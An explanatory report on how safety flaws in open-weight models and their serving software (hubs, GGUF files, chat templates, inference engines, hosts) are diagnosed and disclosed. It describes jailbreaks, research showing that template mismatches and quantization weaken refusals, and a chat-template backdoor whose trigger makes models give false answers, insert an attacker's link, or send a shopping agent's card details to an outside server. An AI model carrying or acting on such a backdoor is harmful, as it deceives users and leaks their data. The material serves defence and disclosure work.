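# Disclosing safety flaws in open-weight AI models and the software that serves them

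## Who builds and runs an open-weight model service, and how flaws are reported

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known examples. People often call such models open source, but the label rarely fits. Most developers release the weights but not the training code or data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

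People who run an open-weight model rely on software written by others, and often on versions of the weights made by others. Before the model reaches users, it may pass through several companies and a few volunteers who have never been in contact with one another. If someone then discovers that an attacker could break into the server, or that the model answers requests its training should make it refuse, that person has to work out whom to tell and how to keep the problem quiet until it is fixed.

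The customary practice in software security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes it. This works most smoothly when one company makes the product, knows its customers and can send them an update, but few open-weight models reach their users that way.

### From the developer to the user's screen

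Qwen3-32B, for example, is a language model with about 32 billion parameters. Its developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, trained it, wrote the documentation and published the weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and republish them. Developers vary in how long they maintain a model after release, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that open models may lack long-term support.

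A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, more memory than most personal computers have. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes up roughly 16 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. Quantization is often the work of a redistributor, a third party that converts, compresses or repackages a model and publishes the result. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically release only the full-precision weights, and community members make the quantized files that people run.

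Most of those files use GGUF, a format that bundles a model's weights, settings and chat template into one file. A language model receives a conversation as one continuous run of text and has no built-in way to distinguish speakers. The chat template is a small program that marks off the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies, and produces the exact text format the model was trained on. It runs on every request, before the model processes anything, so a redistributor can change how a model behaves, by accident or on purpose, without changing its weights. Fogel and colleagues report more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates among them.

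Hugging Face is a model hub, a site where people publish and download model files. It has been the main hub for open weights since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). A hub decides which files it hosts and which warnings appear beside them. Hugging Face has focused much of its security work on pickle, a Python storage format that can run code on a user's machine when they open a file. Because pickle was long the default format for PyTorch, the most common software for training models, Hugging Face shows users what each pickle file would import, according to its *Pickle Scanning*. The company also developed safetensors, a format that holds only data, and it displays results from outside scanners, as described in its *Third-party scanner*.

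Pickle is still used, partly because the safer ways of loading it do not always work. PyTorch's restricted loader fails on 15 per cent of files on Hugging Face, a figure that *SafePickle* (2026) takes from an earlier study. The scanners check for dangerous storage formats but do not interpret what a chat template does. All the maliciously altered templates that Fogel and colleagues tested passed the hub's automated checks.

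Somebody has to load the file into an inference engine to produce text from it. vLLM and SGLang are engines for large servers, while llama.cpp also runs on ordinary laptops. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an engine loads the converted model, splits each prompt into tokens (short fragments of text), generates the reply one token at a time, turns the tokens back into text and manages memory across many simultaneous requests. The paper classifies 929 bugs that users of five engines had reported by December 2024. Over 35 per cent had symptoms other than a crash, such as garbled or wrong output, which a user could easily blame on the model.

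Engines in turn depend on shared libraries. llama.cpp uses one called ggml for its arithmetic. Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a general-purpose templating language, so the engine needs a component that can run Jinja2 templates safely. In 2024, llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, turned out to run templates without sandboxing them, so a malicious template could execute commands on the machine that loaded it.

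Developers seldom write the code that supports their own models in llama.cpp, a leading engine. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, analysed 7,681 changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Across the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the median number from the model's owner was zero, and owners supplied 6.7 per cent of the total. The project's core team wrote 34.4 per cent, and people with no known affiliation wrote another 30.2 per cent. Accepted changes are an imperfect measure, since a developer can also help by answering questions. Still, the people who know how a model runs in llama.cpp are mostly the project's maintainers, who review changes and issue releases, rather than the company that trained it. Since February 2026 the core maintainers have been employees of Hugging Face, which also runs the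 largest hub.

Many users never deal with the engine directly. Some use desktop tools such as Ollama and LM Studio, which build on llama.cpp and add a model catalogue, a simpler interface and their own default settings. Others rent access from a host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers. The same firm can be both developer and host. Alibaba, which developed Qwen3-32B, also charges for dedicated deployment of the model, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025). Finally, the application builder connects the model to a product, writes the model's standing instructions and may filter its inputs and outputs.

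These parties differ a good deal in what they can still do once the model is out, and in whom they can contact.

| Party | What it can change after release | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own files, template and documentation; later versions of the model | Followers of its pages and any hosting customers |
| Redistributor | Its converted files and their settings | People who watch its page on the hub |
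| Model hub | Listings, warnings and scans; it can also take a file down | Publishers of files, and users with accounts |
| Library maintainers | The next release of the library | Projects that follow its releases |
| Engine maintainers | Code, defaults and support for each model, through a new release | People who read its advisories and release notes |
| Desktop tool | The engine version it bundles, and its defaults | Users whose copy checks for updates |
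| Host | Engine, weights, template and filters, for all customers at once | All its customers |
| Application builder | Instructions, filters and choice of model | Its own users |

Only the host and the application builder can repair a running service without waiting for someone else to install a fix. A fix in llama.cpp, for example, reaches Ollama users only after Ollama includes it and they update.

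### Three kinds of flaw

"Flaw" is the broadest term for what can go wrong. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw need not have harmed anyone yet; once harm has happened, the paper uses the term "incident". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to breach a system's security.

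Some flaws are ordinary vulnerabilities in the serving software. In 2024, the code in ggml that reads GGUF files did not check whether it had obtained the memory it needed, so a corrupt model file could crash the program that opened it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, include this case among 529 vulnerabilities they collected from 77 projects. They class 81.5 per cent as traditional software weaknesses, mostly of kinds that security teams have handled for decades. They class the rest as specific to language models, including 28 cases of unsafe loading of pickle and similar files. About two-thirds of the collection came from a single bug-bounty site, so the proportions partly reflect where bounty hunters were looking.

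A model's safety behaviour can also fail. The usual example is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. The weakness is in the weights, so it affects every converted copy and every engine that runs them. There is no faulty code to correct, so the developer has to retrain the model or someone has to put a filter around it. Some jailbreaks also work on models from several developers. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal and observe that the finder has to notify each affected developer separately, because those who receive AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default.

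Other safety failures appear only when a particular model runs on particular software. A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests in conversations that follow one exact format. If a redistributor ships an outdated template, or an engine applies the wrong one, the model receives text in a format it wasn't trained on. *ChatBug*, an earlier study summarised by Fogel and colleagues, found that such mismatches can lead a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The developer's tests pass because they use the right template, and the engine's tests may also pass if they check only that text comes out, so either side can reasonably think the other is responsible.

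### The steps of a coordinated disclosure

The standard vocabulary comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has long relayed vulnerability reports. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* distinguishes the finder, who discovers the vulnerability; the reporter, often the same person, who notifies others; the vendor, who created or maintains the product; the deployer, who has to install the fix; and the coordinator, a neutral body that helps the rest work together. One organisation can hold several roles. A company that hosts Qwen3-32B on vLLM is a deployer of vLLM and a vendor to its own customers.

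For an open-source project, the procedure usually runs as follows.

1. The finder reports privately. Most engines live on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing code, where a project can publish a security policy and switch on a private reporting form. If it has done neither, GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* recommends opening a public request for a security contact that gives no details of the flaw.
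2. The maintainers acknowledge the report, reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is.
3. They write a fix, and the finder checks that it works.
4. Somebody obtains a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number for that one vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, authorised organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers. GitHub is one of them, and maintainers can request a number while drafting their notice.
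5. The maintainers draft that notice, the security advisory, which describes the flaw and its impact and tells users which release repairs it.
6. They publish the fixed release and the advisory, as close together as they can.

Projects also have their own procedures for handling flaws. Under vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, a small named team triages reports, works with the maintainers on the fix and drafts the advisory. For more serious flaws, vLLM may also send a prenotification, a private warning to selected organisations that ship or use the engine, typically a few days before release.

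In one 2026 case, a flaw had a proposed fix well before it had a CVE identifier. On 2 February the security company Cyera told Ollama that a crafted model file could make its server leak the contents of its memory, including other users' conversations. According to the timeline in Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Ollama acknowledged the report on 25 February, after a reminder, and shared a proposed fix, which the researcher confirmed the same day. Ollama then asked the researcher to obtain the CVE identifier. The researcher suggested a GitHub advisory as the quicker route, and warned that users would not see the update as urgent unless it was flagged as a security patch. An application was submitted on 2 March to MITRE, the non-profit that operates the CVE catalogue, but it had not produced an identifier by late April. The researcher then turned to Echo, another organisation that can assign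 CVE identifiers, which issued one within days.

This is Cyera's account, and Ollama might tell it differently, but the official dates support the main point. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists 25 February as the day the flaw became public and 4 May as the day the record appeared. For those 68 days, an attacker could study the fix in Ollama's public code, while companies that track their exposure by CVE number had no record to look up.

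The catalogue covers cybersecurity vulnerabilities, a category that doesn't fit jailbreaks or template mismatches well. Someone who finds one can still report it privately and wait before publishing, but may not get a catalogue number or have an obvious place to post an advisory.

### Copies that nobody can recall or list

The last step, getting the fix to the people who need it, is unusually hard for open-weight models, partly because nobody can recall released weights. A developer can delete the files from its own page, and a hub can remove every copy it hosts, but copies on other people's disks keep working, as do the conversions others made from them. By contrast, a company that serves its model only from its own servers can replace it overnight and cut off abusive customers.

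No one has a list of everyone running a copy. The nearest substitute is to scan the internet for servers that respond. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the scanning firm Censys scanned for 293 days and found 175,108 distinct Ollama servers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once. The researchers could not classify the network behind 16 to 19 per cent of the servers, depending on the method, which makes it hard to find anyone to warn. Other counts differ widely. Cyera puts the number of exposed Ollama servers at roughly 300,000, while Wang and colleagues found 100,706, of which only 8,103 were still responding when they checked. None of these scans can detect a laptop that runs a model behind a home router.

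SentinelLABS found the same 4-bit format on 48 per cent of those exposed servers, so one flaw in how engines handle that format could affect a large share at once. Many servers also lack existing fixes. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 live public services running Ollama and other language-model software, and found that 45.6 per cent had at least one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. Servers left open to the internet are probably worse maintained than most, so the figure for all deployments may well be lower.

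## Finding the layer that holds the flaw

When a quantized copy of a model answers requests the original would refuse, the user can't tell from the replies alone where the fault lies. It could be in the developer's weights, the redistributor's conversion, the chat template, the inference engine or the default settings of a desktop tool. Each party can repair only its own part, so the user needs to locate the fault before reporting it.

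### Starting from the developer's set-up

The most reliable method is to try to reproduce the failure in a reference set-up that uses the developer's original weights at full precision, the official chat template and the engine the developer recommends. If the model fails there too, the fault is in something the developer published. If it doesn't, the finder changes one element of the reference at a time to match the set-up that failed.

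1. Run the reference twice on the same prompts, to see how much the results vary by themselves.
2. Switch to the engine that showed the failure, keeping the original weights and template. For llama.cpp, this means converting the weights to GGUF without quantizing them.
3. Swap in the template from the suspect copy.
4. Restore the official template and swap in the quantized weights.
5. Add whatever the desktop tool or host supplies, such as standing instructions and filters.

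Decoding settings, which control how the engine picks each token from the model's probabilities, have to stay the same throughout. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, investigated reports of odd benchmark scores for one of them. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these scores to wrong decoding settings.

"Full precision" and "official template" can also mean something different for some models. Kimi K3's weights run largely in a 4-bit format by design, so a 16-bit version would not be the original. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that the model comes with a Python program instead of the usual Jinja template, and that vLLM wrote its own version of that program. vLLM's version is therefore one more thing to compare with the developer's.

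The developer's own paid service is often an unreliable reference for testing a local copy of a model, because the service may have extra safeguards. OpenAI warns in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models that people who deploy them may need to add safeguards to match the protections built into its own service. If a finder sees a difference between a local copy and such a service, it may come from a filter that the local copy lacks.

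vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives a real example of this kind of diagnosis, although the failure concerned tool calls (structured requests to outside software) rather than safety. On Moonshot's own service, Kimi K2 completed 1,286 valid tool calls in a benchmark of 4,000 requests. On vLLM it completed 218. A contributor to vLLM produced the formatted prompt outside the engine and sent it in as plain text, which bypassed the engine's handling of the template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the weights were not to blame.

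The cause was a mismatch between the template and vLLM. The template needed an option that marks the start of the model's turn, but did not declare it. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only declared options, so the marker was missing and the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. Moonshot changed its published configuration, and the contributor also proposed a change to vLLM. After this and other fixes, the count rose to roughly 1,000. Part of the remaining gap arose because Moonshot's service had a component that blocks calls to undeclared tools, and vLLM did not.

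### Missing and mismatched templates

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much template errors weaken a model's refusals. The researchers sent 520 harmful instructions to each of several models, first with the correct template and then with the template removed or replaced. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful replies from the four open-weight models. ChatML is a template format from OpenAI.

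| Model | Correct template | No template | ChatML instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% |

Removing the template made all four models less safe. Replacing it made Vicuna far less safe, hardly changed Llama 3, and led Mistral to give fewer harmful replies than with its own template. A finder who suspects a template should therefore test the exact one in the suspect file, because results with a different template may not carry over.

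These models are old now, and newer ones may react differently. Jiang and colleagues also found that a user who could write the opening words of the model's reply obtained harmful answers from Llama 3 up to 94 per cent of the time. Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) helps explain this by citing later research which found that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A template error that garbles the start of the model's turn, as in the Kimi K2 case, could therefore do a lot of damage. When Jiang and colleagues retrained a model to resist these attacks, it became much safer but noticeably less useful.

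### What quantization does to refusal

People who quantize a model usually check that it is still capable but assume that it is still safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality held steady or improved while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method, even though that copy scored 8 points higher on a measure of how closely its text matched reference answers.

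Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, another 4-bit method. None used Q4_K_M, a 4-bit GGUF format, although one of the six Q4_K_M copies failed the paper's further safety checks. Kadadekar also found that copies which had lost refusals tended to stop opening their remaining refusals with the same stock phrases. A score based on this change flagged all nine cases and one near miss, but Kadadekar tuned it on the same data, so it may do worse on other models.

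Rounding every weight to 4 bits slightly disturbs the whole model. In November 2026, Kaya asked whether any change in refusal comes from the particular rounding errors or would follow from any disturbance that large. Kaya gave the same prompts to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and to quantized copies of each, then counted how many replies changed from refusal to compliance and how many changed the other way.

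The 8-bit copies served as a control, since 8-bit rounding hardly alters a model's predictions. Even so, between 3 and 10 per cent of replies switched from refusal to compliance or the reverse, though the overall refusal rate stayed about the same. A few changed replies are therefore weak evidence of a fault.

At 4 bits, two of the models did shift, but in opposite directions. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 per cent of 400 jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8 per cent. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. When Kaya supplied the opening words of a harmful reply, Qwen2.5 3B continued it 24.2 per cent of the time at 4 bits, up from 18.0 per cent. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change.

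Kaya then built altered copies of the two models that had shifted. Some had their rounding errors shuffled among neighbouring weights or replaced by random noise of the same size, and on average these copies behaved much like the originals. Reversing the sign of every error pushed the estimated shift the other way, and doubling the errors made it larger. At half the real error, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, although its predictions on ordinary text had barely changed. So the direction of the shift depended on the specific rounding errors, and a routine quality check could easily have missed the shift.

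A "4-bit" label therefore doesn't show whether compression caused a flaw, so a finder has to test the exact file against its original. Kadadekar found that a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 21 points less often than the original, while in Kaya's test a GPTQ copy of the same model complied 5 points less often. The two used different prompts and different copies, so both results may be right. Kaya's work covers only three small models, and another language model produced most of its labels. Even so, Kaya's results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". That paper's own results also vary a good deal. Deleting a fifth of the weights in Google's Gemma 2 2B reduced its refusals by no more than 2 per cent.

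### Faults in the engine

The bug study by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of what engine faults look like. Wrong output made up 13 per cent of the symptoms they recorded, and they looked more closely at 102 bugs that produced the wrong tokens:

- 37 produced garbled characters
- 20 produced meaningless text
- 17 gave different output on different set-ups, even with randomness switched off
- 15 produced replies that were far too short or never ended
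- 13 repeated the same text over and over

This list doesn't include fluent, helpful answers to requests the model should have refused. That may be because engines rarely cause them, or because users don't notice them or don't think of them as engine bugs. If a model that has stopped refusing also produces garbled or endless text, that is a reason to suspect the engine or the template, but clean text doesn't rule out either one.

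Liu and colleagues sorted the causes into 28 types. Over half of the causes of wrong output were errors in the engine's own functions, such as miscalculating each token's position in the text. Configuration errors were the next most common, and included converting a model at one precision and running it at another. In eight cases the conversion tool wrote a model file that looked complete but was wrong, and gave no warning, so the unquantized conversion in step 2 is worth testing separately. Trying a second engine also helps, though some code is shared between engines, so both may have the same fault.

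### Testing a host from outside

With a hosted model, the finder can send text and read the reply but can't swap the template or inspect the weights. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3 or R1 in late 2025 and described how hosts of the same model differ in quantization, context length and safety filters. The authors work for a service that routes requests between hosts, so they have a commercial interest in such differences.

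Comparing answers doesn't work well. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called for a standard set of tests that any host could run, but noted that models don't always give the same output even with randomness set to zero. Researchers have therefore turned to comparing probabilities.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) gives each hosted service a fidelity score by sending 1,024 fixed prompts to it and to a reference service, then comparing the probabilities of their output tokens. The score is F = 100 × (1 − D/Z), where D is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two probability distributions are, and Z is a scaling constant. Identical output scores 100. A service counts as faithful at 99.5 or above, and as quantized or modified below 95.

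Among 19 services running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the 13 at 16-bit precision averaged 99.7. The six at 8 bits averaged 92.1 and scored 9 points lower on a mathematics competition. Their providers labelled all six as "Turbo", "Fast" or "FP8", so the comparison didn't catch anyone hiding quantization. Gao and colleagues used another company's service as the reference instead of OpenAI's, which they acknowledge is a weaker basis. Their figures need some caution because the paper gives the largest gap in the mathematics scores as both 12.5 and 9.5 points.

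Many hosts don't reveal token probabilities, so *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a project from the Chinese company Tencent, needs them only from a trusted reference. It sends 12 prompts to a host repeatedly, 600 requests in all, and counts how often each answer comes back. From the counts it estimates the host's average deviation from the reference. A second test uses 20 replies of 500 tokens each to look for occasional large deviations, which might occur, for example, if a host sometimes sends requests to a different version.

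Wu and colleagues tried this on seven services running a DeepSeek model. The developer's own service matched the reference, with an average deviation of about zero. All six outside hosts differed from the reference by more than chance would explain, with deviations between 0.12 and 0.57. In the second test, one host had the smallest typical deviation but some of the largest extreme deviations, so an average can hide an intermittent problem. Wu and colleagues stress that their method can't be used to determine which component changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose. A host that recognised the test prompts could also answer them faithfully and treat other requests differently.

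The main results of both projects concern fidelity and performance, not refusal. A low score means that the service differs from the original, but the difference could be harmless or could even come from an added safety filter. To show a safety failure, the finder still has to compare refusal rates directly, and then ask the host which engine, precision, template and filters it uses.

### A worked example

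The figures in this example are invented. A finder tests a model on 500 harmful prompts. In the reference set-up, the model refuses 470 of them (94 per cent). When run from a repackaged 4-bit GGUF file in llama.cpp, it refuses 405 (81 per cent).

To see whether chance could explain the gap of 13 points, the finder works out its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary from one sample of prompts to another:

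√(0.94 × 0.06 / 500 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

That is about 2 percentage points, so the gap is a little over six standard errors wide and would almost never arise by chance. But the true uncertainty would be larger if many of the prompts were rewordings of the same few requests.

Both runs used the same prompts, but this calculation treats them as if they had used different ones. The finder can do better by looking only at prompts where the outcome changed. Suppose 70 went from refusal to compliance and 5 went the other way. If the repackaged file made no overall difference, those 75 changes should split about evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √75, or about 8.7. The difference here is 65, which is 7.5 standard errors. McNemar's test, which Kaya also used, is based on this idea.

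Pairing matters more when the gap is small. If the file had refused 91 per cent, the first method would give only 1.8 standard errors, which is inconclusive. But if 19 prompts had switched from refusal to compliance and 4 had switched the other way, the paired method would give 3.1 for the same gap.

The finder also has to decide how to score replies that are neither refusals nor answers. A test that looks for stock refusal phrases will count gibberish as compliance. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) used a judge instructed to call a reply safe if it contained no unsafe content, and gibberish would meet that definition. A broken file can therefore look dangerous under one method and safe under the other, so garbled replies are best counted separately.

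Next, the finder converts the original weights to GGUF without quantizing them and runs them in llama.cpp with the official template. The model again refuses 94 per cent, so the engine is probably not the cause. The template is easy to swap because, as Fogel and colleagues describe, it is a text entry in the GGUF file's metadata. The finder tests each combination of weights and template in llama.cpp.

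| Weights | Template | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Official | 470 (94%) |
| Original | From the repackaged file | 410 (82%) |
| 4-bit | Official | 465 (93%) |
| 4-bit | From the repackaged file | 405 (81%) |

The repackaged template lowers refusal by 12 points whichever weights the finder uses. Quantization lowers it by 1 point. If 10 prompts changed one way and 5 the other, that 1-point drop would be only 1.3 standard errors and could well be chance. So the template explains nearly all of the gap, though the finder can't tell from these numbers whether the redistributor changed it by mistake or on purpose. If refusal in the last row had been much lower than the two separate effects suggest, say 60 per cent, the template and the quantization would have been increasing each other's effect, and the report would need to cover both.

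### Two common misdiagnoses

In the worked example, a finder who tested only the repackaged file might well have reported that the developer's model was unsafe. A template error looks like a fault in the model because the text is fluent and the software doesn't crash. But it usually has other symptoms, which often affect harmless prompts too. The model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, or its answers may contain stray formatting. The clearest sign is that the failure disappears when the finder formats the prompt separately with the official template and sends it straight to the engine. If doubt remains, the finder can compare the exact sequence of tokens that reaches the model in each set-up.

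The opposite mistake is to blame the engine for sampling noise. Most chat software picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. A finder who tries a prompt once in llama.cpp and once in vLLM may mistake this for a difference between the engines. Switching off the randomness helps. When Kaya did so and generated 100 replies a second time with the same weights and software, every reply matched its first version. But changing the engine or the precision can still turn a borderline refusal into an answer, or the reverse.

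Noise of this kind changes replies in both directions. If 10 per cent of 500 replies change, with 27 moving towards compliance and 23 towards refusal, the net difference is four replies, or less than one percentage point. A bug report that showed only three of those 27 replies could be convincing but mistaken. If most of the changes go in one direction, and do so again on a new set of prompts with the same weights, settings and input tokens, the engine is probably at fault.

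## Choosing whom to tell and writing the report

Sometimes nobody will accept a report, even when the finder has traced the failure to one template, file or engine. In June 2025 the security company Pillar Security told two companies that an attacker could control some of a model's answers by altering the chat template in its GGUF file and republishing the file. Both replied within a week, but neither agreed to fix anything.

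### A flaw that nobody accepted

Pillar's Ariel Fogel first showed the problem on one model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Fogel explained in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (2025) that the altered template contained a backdoor, meaning that it did nothing unusual until a request met a condition the attacker had chosen. Someone who tried the model on a few ordinary questions would have no reason to suspect it.

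Pillar then worked with researchers at Fujitsu to find out how widely the result applied. Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the original template and an altered one, both with and without a trigger phrase in the request. Fogel reported in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (2026) that the main tests took about 72,000 queries.

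In one experiment, the altered template made models answer factual questions wrongly when the trigger phrase was present. Average accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 15 per cent with the phrase and hardly changed without it. Llama 3.1 70B answered one of 500 questions correctly, while Qwen3 4B did best, with 68 per cent correct. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

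In another experiment the template made models include a web address the attacker had chosen. They included it in about 90 per cent of triggered replies when it was visible, 81 per cent when it was hidden from the reader, and 67 per cent when it was encoded. Pillar's summary gives a success rate above 90 per cent and the later paper one above 80 per cent, but both figures are too high for the encoded version. None of the models produced the address without the trigger. The researchers repeated the tests with three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and the choice of engine made little difference.

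They also tested a model inside an AI agent that shops on the web. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the buyer's card details to a server run by the researchers and then completed the purchase as normal. The card and the shop were fake.

All this shows that the attack works, but not that anyone has used it. Fogel calls the number of tampered templates in circulation an open question. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* found Pillar's first article alarming because so few people can see the instructions their models receive, not because it revealed a widespread attack. Pillar sells a product that detects files with tampered templates, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

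Pillar reported its finding to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. Hugging Face asked for more information on 11 June, and Pillar replied the same day that a model's page displayed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository. A user who checked the page could therefore see a clean template and then download a file with a different one. On 13 June Hugging Face decided that this was a display issue and not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but would consider the point in future designs. Pillar contacted LM Studio on 20 June, and LM Studio replied that day that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading ones they trust.

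These are Pillar's summaries of the replies. When Fogel and colleagues wrote up the full study in 2026, neither company had committed to a fix, and altered files still passed the hub's scans.

The companies had a reasonable argument. Developers and redistributors often customise templates for good reasons, such as letting a model use tools, and an engine that runs an altered template is working as it should. If a vulnerability has to be a weakness in a particular product, it is hard to say which product has this one.

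### Who should deal with it

One option is to report the flaw to whoever introduced it, which works well for honest mistakes. A redistributor who shipped an outdated template knows the file, can replace it and probably wants to. In Pillar's case, though, the person who introduced the flaw would be the attacker, and a private report would only warn them. The finder could instead report it to the people who designed GGUF to carry the template and the weights together, but that design also makes the files convenient.

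Another way is to look for the party that can fix the problem at the lowest cost, which economists of law call the least-cost avoider. For a single file, that may well be the user. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares the template in a downloaded file with another copy, such as the developer's, and suggest that companies run it automatically before deploying a model. But every user would have to repeat the check, and most don't know they need to.

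A hub could review templates once for all its users, which looks feasible because the GGUF files on Hugging Face share only about 3,000 of them. Deciding which are malicious is harder, because comparing each one with the developer's original would flag every legitimate customisation. Fogel and colleagues propose scanning for a combination of features typical of a backdoor, and they report that such a scanner would have caught their own files. They concede that a careful attacker could disguise these features, so a hub could catch clumsy backdoors with little effort but couldn't promise that the remaining files were safe.

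A finder can also ask who can reach the people affected. Hugging Face can remove a file or put a warning on its page, but neither step does much for someone who downloaded the file last month. LM Studio opens the file whenever one of its users runs the model, so an update to the program could warn about an unfamiliar template even in an old download, although only for LM Studio's users.

The attacker introduced the flaw, the hub could catch it on a large scale with the least effort, and the desktop tool is best placed to warn existing users. In its reply, LM Studio adds the user as a fourth party that could be responsible. Each company can find a rule that excuses it, since Hugging Face didn't write the template and LM Studio didn't publish the file.

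When a finder decides whom to tell about a flaw, the ability to act on it matters more than fault, so the finder doesn't have to settle who is to blame first. The CERT Coordination Center's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as a process in which people keep asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. The person who introduced the flaw belongs on the list of people to tell if they are likely to cooperate, and anyone else belongs there if they can change something specific.

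In the template case, the finder could ask Hugging Face to display the template of every file, LM Studio to show users when a template differs from the developer's, and developers to sign their official templates cryptographically so that others can verify them. A company can evaluate such a request without first agreeing that its product has a vulnerability. It may still refuse, as Hugging Face did after Pillar raised the display problem, but then the finder at least knows to move on. If the company doesn't reply, the finder should wait longer and eventually escalate.

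### Flaws that don't count as vulnerabilities

Pillar's exchange with Hugging Face was partly about what counts as a vulnerability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the CVE Program's definition, which requires a weakness in a component that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many failures of AI models don't fit this definition. For example, a model that treats one group of people unfairly may have no such weakness and no attacker.

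Cattell and colleagues therefore propose judging a model against its own documentation. The developer would publish an extended model card stating what the model is for (its intent) and which uses and known problems the developer excludes (its scope). A flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope. For example, if the developer states in the card that an image generator's pictures are safe for children, a violent picture contradicts the card, whether or not anyone has attacked the system.

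A finder would submit inputs and outputs and explain which part of the card they contradict. The developer would check that the samples support the claim, then decide whether the problem is in scope. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could examine confidential data from the developer, since a handful of bad outputs may come from a biased selection of prompts. It could also rule that a use the card doesn't mention is in scope if enough people use the model that way.

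The proposal was tried at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference in 2024. Participants received model cards and prepared statistical evidence of flaws, and a panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues think this showed the approach was feasible, but their assessment is not independent, because Ghosh, who works at Hugging Face, is a lead author of both papers.

However, the developer writes the model card and can avoid breaking its promises by making very few. Cattell and colleagues mention the sparse card for an early Mistral model, which was meant as a base for other people's systems. They would let a developer declare that a model has no protections and that certain attacks are out of scope. They also acknowledge that model cards have no standard format. An appeals panel could correct some abuses, but a finder would still be arguing about the developer's wording.

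The proposal also assumes that one organisation is responsible for the system. In the template case, the altered file would contradict Microsoft's card for Phi-4-mini, but Microsoft didn't make the file. No model card describes what a hub must display or what a desktop tool must check. The panel could recognise the flaw and still have nobody to send the report to.

CERT/CC has preferred to handle AI flaws through the existing disclosure system. Its August 2024 paper, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, draws on its work coordinating such cases. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads an AI security response team at CERT/CC's parent institute, gives a practical reason for this in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Someone who finds a problem in one model usually doesn't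 check whether other vendors have it too. CERT/CC can check, contact those vendors, obtain CVE identifiers and publish notes that reach users.

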